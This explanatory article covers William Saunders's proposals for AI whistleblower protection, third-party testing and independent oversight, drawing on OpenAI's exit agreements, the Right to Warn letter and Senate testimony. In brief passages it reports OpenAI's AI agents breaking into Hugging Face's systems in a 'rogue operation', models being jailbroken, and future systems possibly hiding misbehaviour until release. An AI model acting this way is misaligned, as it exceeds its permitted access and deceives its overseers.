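# William Saunders's proposals for AI whistleblower protection and external oversight

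## Why Saunders left OpenAI and what kept employees silent

William Saunders is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2024. After resigning, he argued in interviews, in an essay and before the US Senate that the public should not leave AI companies to judge the risks of their own systems. He called for legal protection for employees who report danger, an official to receive their reports, testing by outsiders, mandatory disclosure and an independent oversight body. These proposals grew out of a dispute inside OpenAI over who should decide whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and out of a contract that kept former employees from discussing such disputes.

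### From the Alignment team to resignation

Saunders spent his three years at OpenAI on the Alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and the Superalignment team wanted methods that would still work on systems more capable than their human supervisors. Saunders wrote on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as William_S, that he first helped develop critiques, a technique in which language models look for mistakes in the output of other language models. He then refined an idea from the researcher Nick Cammarata into a method for having one language model write explanations of the features inside another (a feature is, roughly, an internal pattern that responds to a particular kind of text). OpenAI promoted him to manage a team of four, whose work led to an open-source tool called the "transformer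 debugger". He resigned on 15 February 2024.

All of this was preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Saunders testified under oath at a Senate hearing in September 2024 that he left because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

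Saunders gave the longer account in August 2024 in *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay about how people should make decisions that could end in disaster. He traced his doubts to the drafting of OpenAI's preparedness framework, an internal policy that grades AI systems by how much they could help with cyberattacks, mass persuasion or making weapons, and by how far they could act on their own. The top grade, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger humanity as a whole. The first draft had no rule on whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be Critical. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one.

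Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical systems unless the company could first reduce the risk. OpenAI adopted it, and Saunders gives the company credit for that. But it still bothered him that the chief executive, Sam Altman, would decide whether a system had become safe enough. A Safety Advisory Group would advise Altman, but he could overrule it, and nobody had settled what part, if any, outsiders would play. Then in November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who was soon back in charge. After that, Saunders trusted neither the old board's ability to govern nor the good faith of the company's leaders.

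Saunders wrote this account half a year after he left, and it lacks the executive's side of the conversation. It does fit his testimony, though, and the complaint is fairly modest. He objected to a decision procedure and did not accuse OpenAI of a crime in this episode, which matters a great deal for what the law could have done for him.

Saunders had planned to leave quietly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who thought it was worth staying. He wrote that the contract he received as he was leaving "broke my trust completely".

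### How the exit agreement worked

The pressure came from vested equity. Technology companies pay their staff partly in equity, a financial stake in the company, and Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) notes that it often makes up most of an employee's pay. Employees earn equity in instalments, each of which "vests" once they have worked long enough for it. If they quit, they normally keep the vested equity, and the rest goes back to the company. At OpenAI, equity took the form of "units", which carried a right to a share of future profits.

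The paperwork employees signed when they received their units included a line requiring them to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days of leaving or lose the units. A release of claims is usually just a promise not to sue over past events, and few people at OpenAI seem to have given the line much thought.

The document that then arrived required far more. The exit letter repeated the 60-day deadline, but the General Release lapsed unless the employee signed within seven days (OpenAI, 2024). In return for signing, the employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested" by the leaving date, which was equity the employee had already earned.

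The release included a non-disparagement clause with no end date. It barred the employee from making disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party about OpenAI, its officers or its investors in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation. Another clause required the employee to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and held the employee responsible if any of them disclosed the terms. A third let OpenAI recover the equity, plus its own legal costs, from anyone who broke these promises. The employee also waived any existing claims against the company for retaliation or under whistleblower law, to the extent the law allows.

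The secrecy clause did much to keep employees silent. Former employees could not tell current ones what terms they would face on leaving, and outsiders could not tell whether those who had left were quiet because they were content or because they had a financial reason to be. When readers on LessWrong asked Saunders to confirm or deny that he had signed something when he left, he answered "No comment."

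Saunders later wrote that such an agreement would stop a dissenter from talking to the public or the government. He was right about the public, but the release is less restrictive about the government than he suggested. It does not prevent employees from giving information to, or taking part in, an investigation by a state or federal agency, though they must waive any money that might come from doing so. This exception refers to agencies, not Congress, where Saunders later testified. A frightened employee with a week to decide might well not have understood these terms.

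Saunders signed the agreement, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, did not. Kokotajlo's equity at stake was worth about $2 million, according to a profile in TIME, and he estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wanted to keep the right to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

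Saunders and Kokotajlo were both willing to lose money in order to speak, so it would be unfair to treat the difference between them as one of courage. Kokotajlo gave up his equity, as he then believed, to be free to talk. Saunders kept his claim to his equity and then put it at risk by talking. He told TIME in June 2024 that by speaking he might never get access to "vested equity worth millions of dollars".

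### OpenAI's retreat

Kokotajlo's refusal helped make the agreement public. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox published a report by Kelsey Piper, who had seen the exit documents. According to the report's central passage, which Willison (2024) quoted the same day, the agreement forbade criticism of OpenAI for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation.

Altman replied within a day or so, in a statement that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, but said he had not known. Vox then published a second report, based on leaked documents. Its opening, which AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reproduces,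 describes the threat to vested equity as "fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley". According to Gizmodo, the documents showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company the power to cancel vested equity. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew how his staff were using the clause, but they make it harder to accept his statement that he did not know as a full answer.

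On 23 May OpenAI backed down. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes its message to former employees, which promised that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and release people from existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose name is on the exit letter as general counsel, apologised for the distress.

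Piper, who had broken the story, disagreed with observers who suspected that only a few people had received the message. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not heard from OpenAI, except people with mutual agreements, such as the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but OpenAI released them if they wrote and asked. Her account is good evidence that the withdrawal was real, because she had little reason to flatter the company.

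In June, Saunders still thought he was risking millions, even though OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement. OpenAI's units do not trade on a stock exchange, so former employees could sell them only in tender offers, occasional sales that the company organised and could exclude people from. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise not to cancel his units and still prevent him from selling them, which is probably why Saunders spoke of "access" to his equity.

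The confidentiality agreements that employees had signed on joining also remained in force, including for Kokotajlo. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts, while a confidentiality agreement forbids revealing non-public information, whether or not it is critical. The exit release defines confidential information very broadly, covering not only trade secrets and computer programs but also policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". Employees could now say that OpenAI was reckless, but they could not safely disclose the internal information that had led them to think so.

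When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on AI risk in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that their specific allegations were thin. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements might be the reason for the lack of detail, which is possible. The signatories may also have had no single shocking fact to reveal, only a general worry about how OpenAI made decisions. Saunders's essay seems to fit the second explanation better.

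Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences, and that the letter damaged that trust. His objection is reasonable for sensitive research, since a safety team is not much use if other teams shut it out. It is weaker when the leadership's conduct is in doubt, because confidentiality then protects the people being reported.

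### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers took the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. They filed a complaint and then, on 1 July 2024, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post reported the complaint on 13 July. Nothing public connects it to Saunders.

The whistleblowers complained to the SEC, which has a rule against impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to it, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. They alleged that OpenAI's severance, non-disclosure and employment agreements were illegal because they could penalise workers who wanted to raise concerns with federal regulators.

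Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. They asked OpenAI to commit not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other term that could punish employees for raising concerns. OpenAI's spokeswoman pointed the press to the changes the company had already made. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" because employees who had come to believe that talking was dangerous would still believe it after the wording changed.

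Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa followed on 1 August with narrower questions. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He asked how many requests the company had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had approved each one. He also asked how many SEC investigations it had faced. OpenAI had until 15 August to answer. The question about employee requests is the sharpest, because employees who need the company's permission to go to a regulator must first identify themselves to the company.

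Grassley said he was worried that the agreements might be stifling "protected disclosures", or reports that the law already protects. Those protections did not cover most of what troubled Saunders.

### Where whistleblower law stops

American employers can generally dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower statutes typically forbid retaliation against an employee who reports a certain kind of wrongdoing, usually a breach of law, to certain people. If the employer retaliates anyway, the employee is entitled to a remedy such as reinstatement or back pay. California's general whistleblower statute, which applies to a San Francisco company like OpenAI, covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of a statute or regulation. They must be able to identify a law they think was broken, even if they turn out to be wrong about the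 violation.

The whistleblower system is strongest in finance. Detailed rules govern what firms may do, so a worried employee can usually name the rule at issue, and there is a regulator to report to. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a person whose original information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can collect between 10 and 30 percent of the money. OpenAI asked people to waive this kind of payment in its exit release.

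AI development in 2024 had almost none of this. Kokotajlo told TIME that existing protections did not apply because "there are no rules about a lot of the potentially dangerous stuff". People at AI companies did have the same rights as anyone else to report fraud or discrimination, and the SEC complaint was an attempt to use them, so TIME's broader statement that AI whistleblowers had no such protections goes too far. They lacked protection for reporting that something is dangerous, whether or not it is illegal.

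If a model fails a safety test and the company tells investors that it passed, an employee can go to the SEC, because the false statement may be securities fraud. If the company records the failure honestly but the chief executive releases the model anyway, the release could easily do more harm than the lie. Yet Saunders knew of no law or regulation, as of August 2024, that would have stopped a company from releasing even a system in OpenAI's own Critical category. An employee who objects to such a release therefore has no violation to report, and a confidentiality agreement makes it a breach of contract to tell anyone outside the company.

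Saunders gave the example of a Safety Advisory Group member who objects to a release. He wrote that OpenAI could fire that person and then use their equity to make them sign away the right to talk about it. When OpenAI backed down in May 2024, it addressed these agreements but not the firing, which would probably have been lawful.

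## What he asked for on whistleblowing: legal protection and someone to report to

Saunders raised this problem with the companies before he took it to Congress. On 4 June 2024 he, Kokotajlo and 11 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said that until governments step in, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

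### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. In a follow-up post, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders sorted them by the kind of information an employee could share.

| What the company would promise | Information it covers | Who could hear it |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and no threat to vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
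| A verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert body |
| A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The same bodies and the public |
| No retaliation against people who go public after other processes fail | All confidential information related to a concern | The public |

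The exception for trade secrets is narrow, because Saunders defined them as information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. A dispute over whether a model is safe to release would not count, even though OpenAI's contracts treated nearly everything internal as confidential. The exception also applies only to the promise to allow open criticism. On Saunders's reading, employees whose reports had produced no result could reveal even a trade secret if it was relevant to the danger, as long as they kept such disclosures to a minimum.

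"Verifiably anonymous" means that employees should not have to take the company's word that it can't identify them. Saunders's example of a bad process is a phone line to a single board member, who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing. In his good example, the report goes at the same time to every director, to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter concerns it, and to a technical expert at an independent government body with no regulatory power. That body would keep the company's secrets, but it could warn the public that it had received several concerns and believed the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue.

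Sending the report to everyone at once also avoids a legal risk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people inside AI companies, notes in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the US Supreme Court has denied Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to people who report only inside their company. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI says that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers had also reported internally first, so the 95 percent figure partly reflects how common internal reporting is. The court ruling is the better reason not to rely on an internal hotline alone.

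### Who decides that a channel has failed

Under the promise about going public, employees should first use an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, once one exists. If that process fails, they may go public. Until one exists, they keep the freedom to go public straight away.

Saunders gave the example of Eve, an employee whose company gives itself 30 days to explain how it will address a concern. Eve waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. He thought the company should leave her alone. He did not defend an employee who ignores a working process and posts a rant containing intellectual property.

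The signatories did not say who should decide whether a process is adequate. Silence after 30 days is easy to recognise, but a company could also send a polite reply and change nothing. Saunders wrote that companies should not punish people who go public "claiming the process has failed", which leaves the first judgment to the employee. An employee who had only lost an argument could then call the process inadequate. But letting the company decide would be worse, because a company that wanted to keep concerns from becoming public could approve its own hotline.

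European law offers a solution, which OpenAI (2026) summarises in an appendix to its current policy on raising concerns. EU law may protect people who go public if they reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or that an official report would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A court can later decide whether that belief was reasonable. The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, so the letter's most provocative demand had a fairly ordinary precedent. But the protection OpenAI describes covers possible breaches of EU law, so it might not apply to a release that is dangerous but lawful.

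### From company promises to legislation

Saunders had described the four points as "principles, not laws", meant to guide both laws and company policies. In his testimony on 17 September 2024, he asked the Senate subcommittee for legislation. He said in his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that anyone who wants insiders to speak about problems must make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection. He attached the letter as an appendix.

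Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked the witnesses to expand on whistleblowing. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders replied that employees find it very unclear which parts of government have expertise in which issues, and that they want to reach somebody who understands the problem and has "some ability to act" on it. In his follow-up post, he had been content for the same report to go to a regulator and a technical body with no power. Now he wanted the recipient to have both expertise and authority. This makes sense, because an expert without authority can only pass the warning on to an official, who may lack the expertise to see why it matters. Saunders did not name an agency.

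Saunders told Blumenthal that legal protection should apply to a "suspected harm or risk imposed on society" as well as to a suspected violation of law. This would extend protection to employees who object to a dangerous but lawful release.

Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who had moved to the AI company Hugging Face, supported Saunders and drew on her own experience. She had needed to teach herself when whistleblowing would break her confidentiality agreement. She suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff, and she wanted an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions. This would add to Saunders's point of contact, because people often need advice before deciding whether to report anything. Without such help, an employee faces the company's lawyers alone and may lose the salary that would have paid for their own lawyer. AIWI now runs a private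 version of this service, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, explained that under existing law an employee might have to decide whether a safety problem is enough of a financial matter for the SEC's rules to apply. She said that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". If Congress made certain releases illegal, ordinary whistleblower law would cover more of the reports that Saunders cared about, but it still wouldn't cover reports of dangers that Congress had not foreseen.

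### Keeping out trivial and mistaken reports

A law that protects reports of risk needs some limit, because almost any product "could cause harm". Saunders defined a risk-related concern about that broadly, as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it later. He excluded some obvious misuse, such as an employee using the process to complain about her manager or to leak intellectual property unrelated to a concern. But he set no threshold for how serious the harm must be, and he admitted that anyone putting the principles into practice would have to work out more details.

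In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) favour the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses. Federal law has applied this standard to government employees for decades, and they argue that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. They contrast it with California's frontier AI law, which protects safety disclosures only where the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

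The phrase would work well in many cases. For example, an employee might report that a named model had failed a test for help with biological weapons and that the company planned to release it anyway. That danger is clearly substantial and specific, whereas a general fear that AI is moving too fast is not specific.

Saunders's own complaint about Altman's final say is harder to classify, because he raised it before any particular system had become dangerous. A judge might well find it too general, so although Saunders asked for the law, a standard meant to exclude idle worries could also have excluded his complaint.

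Mistaken reports need a different rule, one that protects employees who reasonably believed in the danger but not those who lied. The bar can also be lower for a confidential report than for a public one, because a competent official can dismiss a mistaken report in an afternoon, while a mistaken newspaper story may do lasting damage to the company and the employee's colleagues.

### Trust, and the missing details

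Joshua Achiam's objection that safety work depends on colleagues keeping confidences is strongest against the principle of open criticism, where the signatories took more care to protect the company's trade secrets than their colleagues' confidences. Saunders imagined a company whose staff say openly among themselves that they do not care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. He thought an employee should be able to repeat this outside the company because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. But it does reveal what colleagues said to one another, and researchers who expect to read their remarks in the press will be slower to voice the half-formed doubts that safety discussions need.

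Saunders told TIME that AI companies were "not really accountable to anyone", and that accountability requires people to be able to share information when an organisation does something wrong. This is a good argument for telling somebody outside the company, but it doesn't show that the public must hear first or hear everything. A confidential point of contact would give Saunders the accountability he wanted and do far less harm to the trust that Achiam wanted to protect, so Saunders's Senate proposals are easier to defend than the letter.

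Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, found the allegations thin. He also complained that the people who sign such letters say little about what safe development would look like in practice, though he thought employees should be able to talk about the risks they see. The signatories could hardly disclose confidential evidence to prove that they needed a safe way to report, because they didn't yet have one. Saunders became more specific under oath, testifying that for long periods OpenAI had security flaws that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

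### What the companies adopted

OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company says in its statement *OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the hotline dates to April 2024, two months before the letter, so it was not a concession to the signatories. The committee did not reassure Saunders, who complained to TIME that Altman sat on every body that might have overseen him.

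In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. In the three-page document, OpenAI (2024) promised no retaliation for concerns raised in good faith, but listed AI safety concerns only as violations of law or company policy. Staff who disagreed with a product launch had to raise it with the team responsible for the subject, which would have sent Saunders's dispute back to the people he disagreed with.

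Other companies were slow to publish their policies. AIWI began campaigning for them to do so in July 2025. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that Anthropic had named its reporting channels on its website but had given further details only in a survey response. Anthropic published part of its policy in December. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. Staff can report anonymously to the executive in charge of that policy, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that executive. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how the system works, which AIWI called a first for the industry. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies in January 2026.

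On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its whistleblowing policy with a much longer one that comes closer to what Saunders wanted. The new policy makes "AI Safety Concern" a separate category, covering any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention. Staff may report to government agencies or Congress without telling the company first. OpenAI also says it has no access to data that would identify anonymous users of its hotline.

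The weak point is how OpenAI handles safety reports internally. The compliance team reviews each report with experts and may pass it to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. It may also conclude that the right people are making the decision. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It promises an update within 30 days for reports of misconduct but sets no such deadline for safety concerns, so an employee who raises one would not know how long to wait.

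AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. But it found no appeal process and no clear evidence that the compliance team is independent of management. It also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. OpenAI has not accepted the principle on going public, except where European law requires it, and its policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct.

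It is hard to say how much of this the letter achieved. Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law already required whistleblower protections, and OpenAI cites the California law in its policy.

The policy's limits became visible within the year. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI asked METR, an outside research group, to audit the incident. Around the start of October OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him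 over how he communicated with the group.

OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting and had failed to remove that access when she asked. The three denied leaking to the press and said their firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), treats the case as proof that self-policing fails. The public evidence does not establish that, since OpenAI has not released the details of the alleged misconduct. Koch also leads AIWI, which campaigns on the issue.

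Even so, the dispute exposes a gap in the policy. OpenAI promises not to punish staff for reporting to an "outside authority", meaning a government body, and METR is not one. METR is much closer to the independent expert organisation that the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted employees to be able to approach, and the promise does not cover conversations with such a group.

Some employees still turn to journalists. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at both companies were worried about unreleased models.

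## What he asked for on external oversight: testing, disclosure and an independent body

Whistleblowing reveals only the dangers that an employee notices and is willing to risk a job to report. Saunders also wanted outsiders to test AI systems routinely and an independent body to oversee the companies. He based his case on how he had seen OpenAI make decisions.

### What he saw at OpenAI

At the September 2024 hearing, Senator Blumenthal asked whether AI companies rewarded employees for safety. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders replied that OpenAI often set a release date and began promising it to customers before deciding how much safety work to do, and that office politics affected that decision. He said OpenAI also wanted to maintain "research velocity", so it was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down. That reluctance would help explain the flaws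 that, by his account, had left GPT-4 open to theft.

Helen Toner gave the senators a more specific example. She said that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to approve releases, and that in the board's early days Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. Toner was relying on public reporting, and Microsoft had denied a similar claim by Kokotajlo.

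Saunders is a good witness on how OpenAI made decisions, but he could say less about their results. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, sent to California's leaders that August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) conceded that the company's lapses had not caused a catastrophe, but said this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

OpenAI gave a different account. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon assured the senators led by Schatz that the company applied "rigorous safety protocols at every stage". Both accounts could be true. When Senator Josh Hawley read out a similar assurance from Altman, Toner agreed that it could accurately describe OpenAI's work, but said the question was how much testing is enough and who decides.

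At OpenAI, Altman could overrule his safety advisers. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Scoop* that Saunders feared one person at the top of OpenAI, or any other company, could someday release a truly dangerous system over everyone's objections, and that he was not worried about any particular product OpenAI was about to release.

Saunders told the Senate there was at least a 10 percent chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years", though he thought it would probably take longer. This was his rough personal estimate of the chance that such a system would exist, which is higher than the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. OpenAI called its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Common Dreams.

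### The oversight he described to the Senate

Saunders asked Congress to require third-party testing "both before and after deployment", and said the results "must be shared". Testing before release could reveal, for example, that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, while the developer can still withhold it. Testing has to continue afterwards because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help its developer tried to block. Saunders said every AI system at the time was vulnerable to them. He also expected that future systems might hide misbehaviour until after release.

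Saunders did not say who should receive the test results. Toner expected much of the government's testing to happen in private, and thought this reasonable. It would be dangerous to publish a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon, so "shared" probably has to mean that officials get the full results and the public gets a summary.

Some of this testing was about to happen voluntarily, because OpenAI and Anthropic had just agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models before and after release. Toner welcomed the agreement but warned that its success would depend on what the testers could access and when. Her warning still applied two years later, when the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether METR and another outside group, Redwood, had received unrestricted access to the logs of a rogue operation by its AI agents. Outside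 investigators who see only what a company selects can do little more than check the company's own account.

Saunders pointed to a framework drafted by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley for the independent body and the disclosure rules. The two-page outline, published by Blumenthal's office, would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit developers, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. Developers would also have to disclose their models' limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate the models. The body would run a public database that included serious incidents.

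Saunders called the independent body and the disclosure rules "important steps". He did not mention licensing, although another witness, the former Meta employee David Evan Harris, strongly supported it. Later in the hearing, Saunders described a lighter approach, in which testers look for certain dangerous abilities and extra requirements apply "only when that point is reached". A licence applies to every company that builds a sufficiently advanced model. The two approaches could be combined if the body registered and tested all such models but kept its strictest conditions for the dangerous ones.

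The lighter approach depends heavily on the tests, because if they miss a dangerous ability, the requirements never apply and the company can release the model as though it were harmless. Saunders said the testing must be rigorous, but that is hard to expect of a company that has already promised its customers a release date.

### Would it harm innovation?

Blumenthal asked all the witnesses whether regulation would hold back innovation or help China. Saunders answered that a large AI disaster would do far more damage, and compared it to Chernobyl, after which countries cut back on nuclear power. He also thought the US could lose its lead through theft. If a foreign government stole an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, the two countries might end up in a standoff, each afraid of how the other would use it.

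The comparison with Chernobyl shows that the industry has a lot to lose from an accident, but not that a particular rule would prevent one or be worth its cost. Saunders had a better answer in the design of his proposal, because a company whose model showed no dangerous abilities would pay for little beyond the testing. He also argued that companies need to know the requirements in advance. Otherwise a company might find a safety problem only after spending billions of dollars on a system, when it would badly want to release the system anyway.

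Toner added that some regulation encourages innovation. She said that when rule changes made banks pay for credit card fraud, the banks developed better card security.

### The principles behind the proposals

A month before the hearing, Saunders set out in *Principles for the AGI Race* how he thought people should make a "high risk decision", meaning one where there are reasonable arguments that an option could lead to disaster. His example was the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Some scientists had worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that it would not. Saunders could accept the test because the evidence was overwhelming, but he would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker. He thought even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom was probably too high.

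His first principle was to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" as circumstances allow. At a minimum, people with no conflict of interest should take part in the decision. Besides greed, he was concerned that people who have worked for years to build something and make it safe find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. Ideally the public would have a say too, as would people in other countries if the risk extends to them. Secrecy might sometimes prevent this, but he wanted any secrecy to be justified by a specific threat. He also noted that a company can ask outsiders about hypothetical cases long before they become real.

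The second principle was to impose a serious risk on others only with overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. Developers would have to write out the case for going ahead, examine the risks as rigorously as the benefits, and have independent reviewers check it for bias. Saunders ranked the kinds of evidence they might offer, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the risk is impossible.
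2. A solid theory of the technology that gives a precise estimate of the risk.
3. A "safety case", an argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Tests that do bring out danger, after which the developers understand the cause and fix every similar problem.
6. Tests that bring out danger, after which the developers patch only the behaviour they saw.
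7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers find serious flaws.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. "Vibes", or a general impression that the system is probably fine.

Saunders thought the first kind was impossible for AI and the second probably impossible, so a safety case is the best a company could realistically offer. Third-party testing without a safety case provides the fourth kind at most. His Senate proposal was therefore much weaker than his own standard, though still much better than letting a company rely on an argument that no outsider had checked. He called the sixth kind "unacceptably perilous" where a catastrophe is possible, because developers who don't understand a problem can't know how many similar ones remain.

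### The tenfold margin

Saunders also wanted a margin for error. He wrote that benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs would not justify a serious risk, but perhaps benefits 10 times as large would, if the people deciding were confident that their estimates weren't wrong by a factor of ten.

A commenter on LessWrong replied with a counterexample in which a US government project has an 8 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover and a more careless Chinese project has a 50 percent chance. In the example, independent experts with access to both projects made these estimates, so they are reasonable. If the US project replaced the Chinese one, the risk removed would be only about six times the risk added. The tenfold rule would therefore stop the US project and leave the world with the more dangerous one. An 8 percent risk would be justified only if the rival's risk were at least 80 percent.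 A project with a risk above 10 percent could never pass on these grounds, even if its rival were certain to cause a takeover.

The counterexample works only if the US project replaces its rival. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one ends in a takeover is 1 − (0.92 × 0.50), or 54 percent, which is higher than the risk from the Chinese project alone. People who say they must race because their rivals are more reckless often leave out the possibility that both projects go ahead. But the commenter still showed that a fixed ratio can forbid the safer choice.

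Saunders replied that he no longer endorsed a tenfold margin for percentage points of existential risk, and that he might prefer something like a 95 percent chance that the decision does more good than harm, after allowing for the decision-maker's bias. This is a better rule, since the US project could pass it if the evidence were strong enough. It is also easier to abuse, because a company can persuade itself that it is 95 percent sure. Another commenter suggested asking how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, and how much they agreed. That would make independent review central to the rule, as Saunders's other arguments suggest it should be.

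### Accountable to whom?

The commenter Raemon doubted the first principle, arguing that an organisation that tries to answer to the general public tends to produce public relations instead of telling the truth. He quoted an essay that recommends answering to a smaller group instead, such as auditors or a non-profit board, who can examine the organisation closely and understand complicated reasons for what it does. The group should work openly enough for the public to judge it, and its members should not be so close to the organisation that they share its blind spots.

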